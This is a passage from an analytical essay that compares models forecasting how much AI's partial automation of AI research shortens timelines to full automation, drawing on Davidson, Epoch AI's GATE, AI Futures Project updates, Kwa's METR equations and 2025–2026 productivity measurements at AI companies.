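Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues the opposite. Epoch AI expects AI progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure and considers a software-only acceleration unlikely. One reason is that experiments and ideas may be complements. Among software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this suggests that experiments matter, but accepts that it doesn't show how much a shortage of them would slow progress.

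Recent trends show why spending looks so important. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computation has doubled every seven months since 2022, or 3.3-fold a year. FLOP per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending must account for most of the rest, roughly 2.6-fold a year. If software efficiency triples each year, then in logarithmic terms software accounts for 48% of the growth in effective compute, spending for 41% and better chips for 11%.

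Most of that spending growth comes from investors paying for AI they expect to exist, and they would probably keep doing so for a while even if today's AI did no useful research. Only the growth that happens because AI has already raised revenue or output is a loop. In a model where spending tracks output, that part is small before full automation. If AI raised world economic growth by 4 percentage points, the continuous growth rate of effective compute, now about 229% a year, would also rise by 4 points, which is less than a 2% increase in the rate.

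Profits could strengthen the spending loop more than economic growth does. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. Such a chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would draw trillions of dollars into making chips. This argument works well for the years just before full automation, when AI can do whole jobs. AI that does only parts of jobs earns less, and even with enough money, it takes time to add the fabs, memory and power needed for more chips.

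*GATE* is the model in which spending matters most. Spending on computing peaks at more than 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when Epoch AI published the model in March 2025. In the default run, over a fifth of world output goes into AI from the start because the model's planner foresees how valuable full automation will be.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the model's optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to data centres for Stargate. When they added investor uncertainty and companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research, initial investment fell only from 24% of world output to about 15%. They say they can't pin down why actual investment is so much lower. Investors' mistakes may explain some of the gap, but a model that misses actual spending by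 this much is weak evidence about how strongly spending responds to AI.

Its results for economic growth are more informative. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, even with the default run's bottlenecks between tasks (a rho of −0.65). With all their cautious options switched on, including workers who never move to new tasks, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation. They consider the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Even 20% annual economic growth would add only 17 percentage points to effective compute's current growth rate of 229% a year, a 7% increase in that rate.

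*GATE* can't settle whether software leads, because its structure rules out very fast software progress without extreme economic growth. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in the model could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% that year.

The size of the economy also limits growth in spending. At 2.6-fold a year, spending would go from its early 2025 level to 10% of world output in about four years. After that, it could grow quickly only if output did, and the loop through output would become much more important than it is now. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that the trends in compute, investment and power can feasibly continue until 2030, and lists substantial automation of research as one of a few things that could push AI progress off trend.

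### How large the returns are

These positions differ on the size of the returns, on how quickly each loop responds, and on which tasks AI takes over first.

A hardware return of 2 is about as defensible for future AI chips as a return of 5. With a return of 2, explosive growth needs AI to do 50% of hardware research if it automates nothing else, compared with 20% at a return of 5. If AI automates the same share of everything, the threshold is 22% instead of 13%. Hardware research would still have twice the weight of software research.

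If experiments supply two-thirds of the input to software research, f_S reaches only about a third even at full automation. Software research would then contribute about 0.33 to the sum, as much as AI doing 7% of hardware research would.

Epoch AI adds that a loop that starts above the threshold may not stay there. Economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and Epoch AI says a similar value in AI research would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency rose tenfold.

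With middling returns to software research, a fixed supply of experiments soon ends the acceleration. Suppose thinking and experiments start with equal weight, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, and r starts at 1.2, the median estimate in Davidson and Houlden. As AI labour grows while experiments stay fixed, thinking loses weight, and r falls below 1 once software is 2.2 times as efficient. If r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, the acceleration lasts until software is about 70 times as efficient. The elasticity is little more than a placeholder, because it comes from manufacturing, a distant comparison, and direct estimates for AI companies run from near zero to well above 1.

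The software term may also be too high because AI agents soon run short of ideas, as METR's agents did on NanoGPT. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 could improve leading algorithms about as much as a professional could in a week, but running an agent twice didn't match two weeks of professional work. Better AI could still add a lot by finding ideas that earlier agents missed.

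### How quickly each loop responds

Hardware's return of 5 is a long-run figure that takes a long time to reach. If AI permanently doubles research input in both fields, the doubling equals less than eight months of ordinary growth in software, where input was already tripling every year, and 14 years of ordinary growth in hardware, where input was growing 5% a year. But the extra hardware research accumulates slowly.

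The next table shows how much the doubling improves software and new chips, assuming no parallelisation penalty, no further feedback and a one-year delay for chips.

| Years after the doubling | Software efficiency (return of 1) | FLOP per dollar of new chips (return of 5) | FLOP per dollar of new chips (return of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | no gain | no gain |
| 3 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
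| 5 | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.0 times | 4.7 times | 1.9 times |

Chips overtake software after a little over four years with a return of 5, and after more than a decade with a return of 2. Both chip columns make the hardware loop look stronger than it is, because they cover only the newest chips, and a company's older chips don't improve.

If full automation arrives within about four years of AI starting to do much of the research, the software loop should contribute more, even if hardware research has five times the return of software research. If it takes 15 or 20 years, the hardware loop has time to catch up and could well contribute more. Much of the disagreement over which loop matters more is about how long partial automation will last.

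### Which tasks AI takes over first

With a hardware return of 5, AI doing 5% of hardware research contributes as much to the condition as AI doing 25% of software research. With a return of 2, AI would have to do 12.5% of hardware research to contribute as much. Whether software contributes more than hardware therefore depends on whether AI's share of software research is already more than five times its share of hardware research in the first case, or more than twice in the second.

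Epoch AI argues that research jobs in general are hard to automate. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, including just one of the five most important. It then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 similarly label the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needs physical presence or long stretches of independent computer use. On this view, AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research.

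Epoch AI's argument is stronger for hardware than for software. Process engineers have to run wafers through machines, much as medical scientists have to handle samples. AI researchers and chip designers work at computers. For that kind of work, the obstacle Epoch AI describes is long, independent projects, and AI has been getting better at those.

Epoch AI calculates that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so companies selling AI have more to gain from automating ordinary work than research. Automating ordinary work would raise the production term f_Y, which has a weight of only 1. But AI companies can sell AI for office work and also use it on their own algorithms, which is a further reason to expect AI to help software research earlier than chip research.

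### What bottlenecks do to the condition

The condition uses the Cobb-Douglas version of the task model, and Davidson and colleagues state that the 13% threshold depends on this. With a negative rho, weak links reduce what each extra AI worker adds. They call this endogenous dampening and cite 2026 work on it by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

Davidson and colleagues answer that AI can keep automating new tasks, and that dampening doesn't stop explosive growth if it does so fast enough. The CES function shows how fast that is. For AI labour to keep its weight in research, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, f/(1−f), has to grow at

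−rho/(1 − rho) × the growth rate of AI labour per person

At a rho of −0.5, the ratio has to grow a third as fast as AI labour, and at −2, two-thirds as fast. Suppose AI labour grows tenfold a year, which is about what a threefold gain in software efficiency and a 3.3-fold gain in chips provide. Starting from 20% automation, the share of tasks that AI does would have to rise as follows:

| Time | rho = −0.5 | rho = −2 |
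|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| After 1 year | 35% | 54% |
| After 2 years | 54% | 84% |
| After 3 years | 71% | 96% |

Kwa's curve for the automated share f gives a way to judge whether this is realistic. On this curve, f/(1−f) grows v times as fast as effective compute, and Kwa's range for v is 0.24 to 0.67. If AI labour grows at the same pace as effective compute, v must be at least 0.33 when rho is −0.5, which is well within that range, and at least 0.67 when rho is −2, which is the top of it.

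Slower automation weakens both loops but does not stop them. With v at 0.4 and rho at −2, research input near full automation grows 0.6 times as fast as AI labour. Multiplying the returns by 0.6 leaves the software weight at 0.6, too low to cross the threshold even if AI does all of the software research. The hardware weight falls from 5 to 3, or from 2 to 1.2, so the hardware loop stays above the threshold. Bottlenecks between tasks therefore weaken the software loop most, although it is the faster one, because its return starts so close to 1. Hardware research has more room, but it also depends more on equipment and test wafers, which AI labour cannot replace.

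## How many years partial automation removes from a forecast

The timeline shift is how much earlier full automation arrives in a model when AI helps with the research than when it doesn't. To measure it, a forecaster runs the model twice, changing only whether AI's work feeds back into research and spending. Both runs use the same definition of full automation, the same effective compute needed to reach it, and the same plans for hiring people and buying chips.

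In the forecast run without AI's help, companies still demonstrate AI systems but don't use them, and investors who see the demos keep paying for larger training runs. If a forecaster also removed those investors, the difference between the runs would combine the effect of AI's work with the effect of investors' hopes.

A model run in which people work without AI has become harder to set up, because AI already contributes to the progress that forecasters observe. If AI now makes progress 1.25 times as fast, and the current trend implies eight more years to full automation, people working alone would need ten.

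Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve alone. Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows tenfold, and people alone would have increased it by only 0.8 factors of ten. A forecaster who divides by the human-only figure concludes that each factor of ten adds 3.75 doublings, when it actually adds three. If full automation needs 12 more doublings, the forecaster will predict it in 3.2 years instead of 4.

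### Why two published dates don't give the shift

Published dates for full automation differ for many reasons besides the feedback loops. For Davidson's model alone, his best-guess run gives 2044, the median of his 10,000 random runs is 2043, and AI Futures Project gives 2040 using his settings.

The random runs use the same range of training requirements as Cotra's biological anchors, whose median is 2053. Partial automation doesn't account for all of the ten-year gap between 2043 and 2053, because Davidson also assumed faster growth in spending on the largest training run and let companies make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI work longer on each task.

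Updates to a single model have the same problem. In April 2026, Lifland brought his median forecast for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2030. AI Futures Project explains that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and that Lifland had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. None of these changes raised the model's estimate of how much AI helps researchers.

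### A toy case

Suppose people working alone would need eight years to go from AI that can do 20% of research tasks to AI that can do all of them. Assume that f, the share of tasks AI can do, rises evenly as this work is completed, and that AI multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1−f), the minimum gain from the task model. Each small part of the work then takes (1−f) times as long as it would without AI. The average of 1−f is 0.4, so the work takes 3.2 years and AI saves 4.8 years.

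Partial automation saves the most time near the end. Going from 20% to 60% takes 2.4 years instead of 4, and going from 60% to 100% takes 0.8 years instead of 4.

Suppose that AI speeds up only half of the growth in effective compute, because the other half comes from spending that AI doesn't affect. Progress runs at 0.5 + 0.5/(1−f) times its old speed. The crossing takes 4.2 years instead of 8, so AI saves 3.8 years.

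Both versions leave out diminishing returns. A forecast can include them by having AI multiply research input by 1/(1−f) and using the law of motion to calculate the resulting progress. The table assumes that the crossing covers four factors of ten, all progress comes from research, and there is no parallelisation penalty. It also assumes that human research input grows just fast enough for humans alone to complete the crossing in eight years.

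| What AI speeds up | Years to cross | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| All progress, with no diminishing returns | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Half of progress, with no diminishing returns | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Research input, r = 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Research input, r = 1 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Research input, r = 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

At r = 1, diminishing returns remove more than half of the saving. The estimates in the last three rows are also conservative because the minimum gain assumes that AI does just enough work on each of its tasks to replace people.

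### The shift in the Full Takeoff Model

In Davidson's simulation, the crossing takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about 5 with all three loops on, so AI makes it about 2.5 times as fast and saves about 7 years. Subtracting those 5 years from the 8 in his simpler calculation would mix two models and understate the saving as 3 years.

The toy case without diminishing returns also gives a factor of 2.5, since 8 divided by 3.2 is 2.5. Davidson says his simulations are "strikingly similar" to a toy model of his own. The agreement is partly luck, because his full model has diminishing returns, which reduce the saving, but also lets AI do far more on each automated task than people did, which increases it.

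In his simulations, most of the speed-up also comes near the end. The median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, 2.4 years when it is five years away, 1.2 years with two years left, and 0.2 years with one year left. Five years before full automation, a forecaster would see software improving only about a fifth faster than it had five years earlier.

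Davidson also compared his dates with those from biological anchors. He attributes about 6 years of the difference, including the effect of the spending loop, to AI that speeds up progress before it can do everything. Another 2 years or so come from faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run. Some of his other changes push the date later, so the net difference in his best-guess case is 6 years.

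He lists the net difference for three levels of training requirement:

| FLOP to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms | Factors of ten between 20% and full automation | Date in biological anchors | Date in Davidson's model | Net shift he lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

The last row lists a shift of 8 years, but its dates are 12 years apart, so one of its entries must be wrong. The biological anchors dates are for transformative AI, which is an easier target than full automation. The shifts would be larger if both columns used the same target.

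### Why an earlier start saves more

The shift depends heavily on how much weaker the first useful AI is than fully capable AI. Suppose full automation is 8 factors of ten away, people alone cover half a factor of ten a year, and AI gives no help until it can do 20% of research tasks. After that, it speeds up progress as in the toy case without diminishing returns. Human effort alone would take 16 years in every row below.

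| Factors of ten between 20% and full automation | Years until AI can do 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Total | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 7.2 |

With a wider gap, the transition from 20% to 100% takes longer but ends sooner, because AI starts helping when there is still a long way to go. Davidson finds the same trade-off in his model. The wider gap also explains most of the increase in years saved across his three cases, where the gap grows from 3 to 4 to 6 factors of ten as the requirement rises. For those gaps, the toy case saves 3.6, 4.8 and 7.2 years, which rises about as steeply as his 5, 6 and 8 years. That makes 8 years more believable than 12 for the last case.

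Some arguments for a slow transition are therefore also arguments that partial automation removes many years from a forecast. AI took decades to go from the level of weak human players to champions in chess, Go and checkers, and Davidson counts this among the best evidence for a slow transition. If research is like those games, AI will be able to help with it for many years before it can do all of it.

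The gap may also be narrower for other reasons. Companies often have to reorganise a job before AI can do part of it. If that is usually too much trouble, AI will do little research until it can do nearly all of it, and partial automation will remove few years from the forecast. A sudden jump in capability would have the same effect. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human level, worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

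A fast transition isn't evidence of a large shift in the forecast, because the gap may have been narrow. The median crossing time in Davidson's random runs is 2.9 years, shorter than the 5 years of his best guess, mainly because those runs tend to have narrower gaps. In his simpler calculation, people alone could cross a hundredfold gap in two or three years, so AI could save at most that much time.

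### How the AI Futures Model lost two years

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, and the project breaks down the five-year figure. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. A superhuman coder is a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder, because it has to match a company in which every coder is as good as the company's best, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies.

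About two of the five years come from a lower estimate of how much AI affects research before full automation. Updated estimates, mostly of time horizons, add about one year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about another year, and so does including experiment compute as an input.

The two years have two causes. One is that the old model's developers had left out diminishing returns without noticing. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software progress ran twice as fast forever, so ten years of progress took five. Under the law of motion, the same doubling saves less than eight months in total.

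The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research when it was halfway to a superhuman coder. It assumed that AI at the halfway point, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, would provide half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, AI at the halfway point would make it three times as fast. The new model predicts much smaller speed-ups at intermediate stages. According to the project, a bug caused half of this difference and an optimistic choice of method caused the rest.

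These two years measure only how much the estimated shift shrank between versions, not how large it still is, because both versions include the loop.

### The updates of 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and added two ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Besides time horizons, the forecasts now use AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The three methods gave similar dates. The forecasts also became explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as technology allows.

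The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubles coders' speed, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This calculation includes no speedup from AI helping with research beyond what the recent trend already contains, yet the full model gives similar results. Further help from AI therefore probably did not shorten the forecast by many years by August 2026, at least for automating coding. The help may also have been large but cancelled out by the slower growth of staff and chips in the full model.

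The August version also models the leading company's training run explicitly, so a better algorithm raises capability only once the company has trained a new AI with it. This slight delay in the software loop makes the predicted progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower.

Three months later, the dates moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, which they took to mean that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance.

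Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. A simpler extrapolation, which assumes that AI's help stays at its recent level, gives July or September 2027. This difference of five to seven months is the closest thing in the update to a measured timeline shift, but the feedback loop doesn't account for all of it, because the filtered runs also tend to start with an AI that has better research taste. When the researchers also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the filtered dates moved later.

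A shift measured this late has to be small, because AI can't save more time than remains. The trend already includes the years AI has saved.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and called their analysis of why the model had been wrong highly preliminary. One estimate for one company also had the most influence on the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

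### METR's simpler model

Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR fits into two equations. One describes how fast software efficiency S grows:

yearly change in S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, so L/(1−f) is their labour on each task that AI can't do. C is the company's computation. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computation help, respectively, and β measures how quickly research gets harder.

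The other equation is the S-shaped curve that links f to effective compute, C × S. The two equations form the software loop. This is the only loop in the model because Kwa fixes the schedules for staff and computation in advance. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and 2-fold in 2030, then slows gradually to 1.25-fold growth in 2058.

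Kwa puts the median date for 99% automation of AI research at late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The date is most sensitive to β and to the steepness of the automation curve. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves to 2034. Kwa concludes that the date falls after 2036 only if research gets harder quickly and automation is also slow, or if progress stalls.

With every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range, the equations give early 2033 as the date AI reaches the 99% level. If the share of research that AI does stays at its January 2026 value of about 38%, with everything else the same, AI reaches the same capability about nine months later. With labour's weight at the top of his range, the difference is a little over a year.

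The shift is this small because α is only about 0.21. By the time AI can do 99% of research, people supply 62 times as much labour per remaining task as in January 2026, but 62^0.21 is about 2.4. Most of the progress in the model comes from computation, which keeps growing in both runs. Two forecasts can therefore both give a date in the early 2030s, even if partial automation saves seven years in one and less than a year in the other.

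The AI Futures Model's doubling difficulty growth factor sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. According to Kwa, changing this parameter could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The parameter has such a large effect because it determines whether the time horizon can become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, infinitely many doublings together take only ten times as many orders of magnitude as the next one. If the doublings never get easier, the horizon stays finite, and the date depends on which horizon the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs.

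Kokotajlo's test in December 2025 found a smaller but still large effect. When he replaced his accelerating trend with a steady exponential, his forecast for the Automated Coder became five years later, moving to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, the forecast moved up to 2030. These changes are as large as most published estimates of how many years partial automation removes, but they don't come from AI helping researchers.

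Lifland and colleagues largely accepted the point. In August they called the disagreement over this trend a huge weakness of the time-horizon method, and they gave coding uplift the most weight in their forecasts. They think coding uplift also grows faster than exponentially, but that this matters much less because people disagree less about an Automated Coder's uplift than about its time horizon.

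### What GATE can show

In *GATE*, automation affects research only through spending. Unlike Davidson's model, *GATE* does not split AI research into tasks, although AI Futures Project describes it as doing so.

AI Futures Project reports that the model reaches full automation in 2034 with median settings, but this date alone doesn't show how many years partial automation removes from the forecast. A second run in which AI could never raise output would be difficult to interpret, because the model's planner invests in anticipation of full automation and would no longer make that investment. A cleaner test would take the investment path from the normal run, remove only the part that AI's extra output pays for, and compare the dates.

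That shift would probably be small on current trends. With 20% economic growth, effective compute would grow 7% faster, which would shorten an eight-year forecast to about seven and a half years.

The next table collects the estimates. The first and last rows don't come from published runs with the loops on and off.

| Estimate | Finish line | Loops included | Years removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case, r = 1 and up | All research tasks | Any loop that raises research input | 2.1 to 4.8 |
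| Davidson, same model with and without AI's help | All cognitive tasks, starting from 20% | Software, hardware, spending | About 7 |
| Davidson, effect of early AI compared with biological anchors | All cognitive tasks | Software, hardware, spending | About 6 |
| Davidson, net difference from biological anchors | All cognitive tasks, compared with transformative AI | Software, hardware, spending, plus other changes | 5, 6 and 8 |
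| AI Futures Project, new model compared with old | Superhuman coder | Software | About 2 fewer than before |
| *GATE* | Essentially all tasks in the economy | Spending | No figure |
| Kwa's equations, middle of each range | 99% of AI research | Software | About 0.75, or a little over 1 with more weight on labour |

Davidson's estimate of seven years is longer than Kwa's nine months mainly for three reasons. Davidson starts from AI that does 20% of the economy's tasks and assumes that computation grows far more slowly than it has since. He includes two more feedback loops than Kwa does. He also lets AI do much more work on the tasks it takes over than people did.

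### Do the shifts survive the objections?

Some objections to these forecasts apply almost equally to both runs. A war over Taiwan, a shortage of good training data, or the discovery that current methods can't reason reliably and need replacing would delay full automation whether or not AI helps with research. These are reasons to forecast a later date, but they have little effect on the number of years that partial automation removes. If anything, that number could grow, because AI would have more time to help.

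**Deployment lags.** Davidson's model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it can do the work. If they instead take a year to hand each newly automated task to AI, the crossing in the toy case without diminishing returns takes about 4.7 years instead of 3.2, and the saving falls from 4.8 years to 3.3. The one-year lag delays the crossing by a year and a half because progress is fastest at the end, when a company using last year's automation loses the most progress.

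Davidson allows for all such frictions by making the transition about 30% longer, which raises his estimate of its length from 5 years to 6.5. If people working alone would still need 12 years, partial automation then brings full automation forward by 5.5 years instead of 7.

The delay is probably longer for the spending loop, because it depends on AI spreading through ordinary businesses. In Davidson's median simulation, world output has a doubling time of 8.4 years when full automation is five years away and 2.4 years when it is two years away. He says the simulation's lack of deployment lags strongly suggests these growth rates are too high. The part of his 6 years that comes from spending is therefore the least reliable.

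**Slow reassignment of staff.** If only half of the people whose tasks AI takes over find useful work on the remaining ones, the speed-up at each value of f is (1−f/2)/(1−f). This is the same as if AI sped up only half of the growth, so the crossing again takes 4.2 years and AI saves 3.8. Wasting half of the freed labour reduces the saving only moderately, because near the end so many people have been freed that even half of them add a lot of labour to the few remaining tasks.

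In the public version of Davidson's model, lowering lambda from 0.7 to 0.1, which makes the parallelisation penalty harsher, delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 on the best-guess settings. On faster settings the delay is only two or three years. A lambda of 0.1 is extreme, since doubling the number of researchers would then speed up research by only 7%. The harsher penalty also slows the progress people make without AI, so it reduces the number of years saved by partial automation by less than five.

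The penalty may not apply fully to AI even when AI adds parallel workers, because copies of an AI can share what they learn more easily than people can. But a thousand copies of one system may all try the same idea.

**Missing superhuman AI.** Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, couldn't tell how the model accounts for AI speeding up research as it becomes faster and more capable. He thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance and called them "fatal". When he ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He also noted that the model doesn't separate the computation used for experiments from the computation used to train and run AI.

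Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, and he acknowledged that he and Epoch AI may hold different empirical views. But his complaint about research fits how the model works. If money is the only route from AI to research, a company whose AI becomes ten times better at designing experiments gets no research benefit until that AI also earns more. *GATE*'s 2034 forecast therefore leaves out most of the software loop, which the model can't represent.

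## Checking the models against the speed-up measured in 2025 and 2026

A forecast that includes the software loop also implies a value for today's speed-up, which researchers and AI companies have tried to measure. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because they measured different things.

A company can report the share of its code that AI writes, the output of its engineers, the pace of its research, or how quickly its AI models become more capable. These numbers can differ widely within one company. Suppose AI writes 80% of the code and each engineer merges eight times as much code as before. If coding was half of the job, the engineers are about 2.8 times as productive by Kwa's calculation. If people supply 40% of the research input and experiments the rest, research input rises to about 1.5 times its previous level. If half of capability growth comes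 from research and half from buying more computation, capability grows only 1.25 times as fast.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also cites Anthropic's figure for the share of whole pieces of research work that Claude "leads", which rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The paper describes this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own AI models to rate who led the work.

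A forecaster can turn either figure into an automated share f. If coding was half of the job, the 80% figure for code gives an f of at most 0.4, and an f of 0.4 would multiply research labour by at least 1.67. The 26% figure gives a multiplier of at least 1.35, but it leaves out the many tasks on which AI helps a person who stays closely involved, so the true f is probably higher.

OpenAI publishes more about its agents' activity. By its September report, its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June they had done less than people. A post on the same report by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $50 in April to $600 in late August. By October it was $2,400, and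 the heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day, according to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026). The dollar figures use list prices, so they overstate what the agents cost OpenAI. A "workday" can also go to an attempt that fails.

The update is more useful on how often agents succeed. From March to October, OpenAI's estimate of their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run trained models.

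Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same data much less favourably. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. An extrapolation of METR's time horizons from index scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

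Naam's point about levels is strong, but part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for that would shrink the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The point about growth is weaker, because researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down, and because OpenAI's own figures for longer tasks roughly doubled in seven months.

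Agents can also help a lot even if they can't work unsupervised for long. A researcher who checks on an agent every 15 minutes can still finish a day's work in a morning.

### How much faster people work

METR ran the best-known controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers, who had worked for years on large open-source projects, listed real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most chose a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, an article on the trial, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

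Those AI models are now old, so the slowdown itself is not evidence about late 2026. The developers' mistaken beliefs about their speed matter more, because most later figures are also people's own estimates.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up. Tasks took returning developers about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. Many developers declined to submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the study probably missed the tasks where AI helps most.

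In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, Bravansky and Mahamud avoided this problem by letting everyone use AI. They randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and it is the kind AI does best, because timing the script shows immediately whether a change worked. It also compares the two models with each other, not with working without AI.

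Surveys give higher numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite two. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that their output was around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

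METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the answers came from informal Slack polls that people filled in with little effort, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

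Counting output avoids relying on people's beliefs about the speed-up, but it doesn't measure what the output is worth. He et al. found that developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests (packages of code changes) as at baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If releases are closer to what users value, most of the extra code never reached them. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code may likewise have led to a smaller rise in research results, but nobody outside the company can check.

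### How much faster research goes

Having more code or more agents does not show that research is going faster, a point TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* makes about OpenAI's activity figures. For example, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but Help Net Security notes that OpenAI linked the rise to both its coding agents and more available compute.

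OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers allow a rough estimate of the research speed-up. If a team would be equally satisfied with 60% of its staff and agents or all of its staff and no agents, it values the agents as much as multiplying its labour by 1.67 (1/0.6). By the same reasoning, a team willing to give up 30% of its compute values the agents as much as multiplying its compute by 1.43 (1/0.7). In a Cobb-Douglas formula, the two answers imply the same benefit if labour has a weight of about 0.4 and compute about 0.6. With those weights, the agents would let a team do about 1.2 times as much research.

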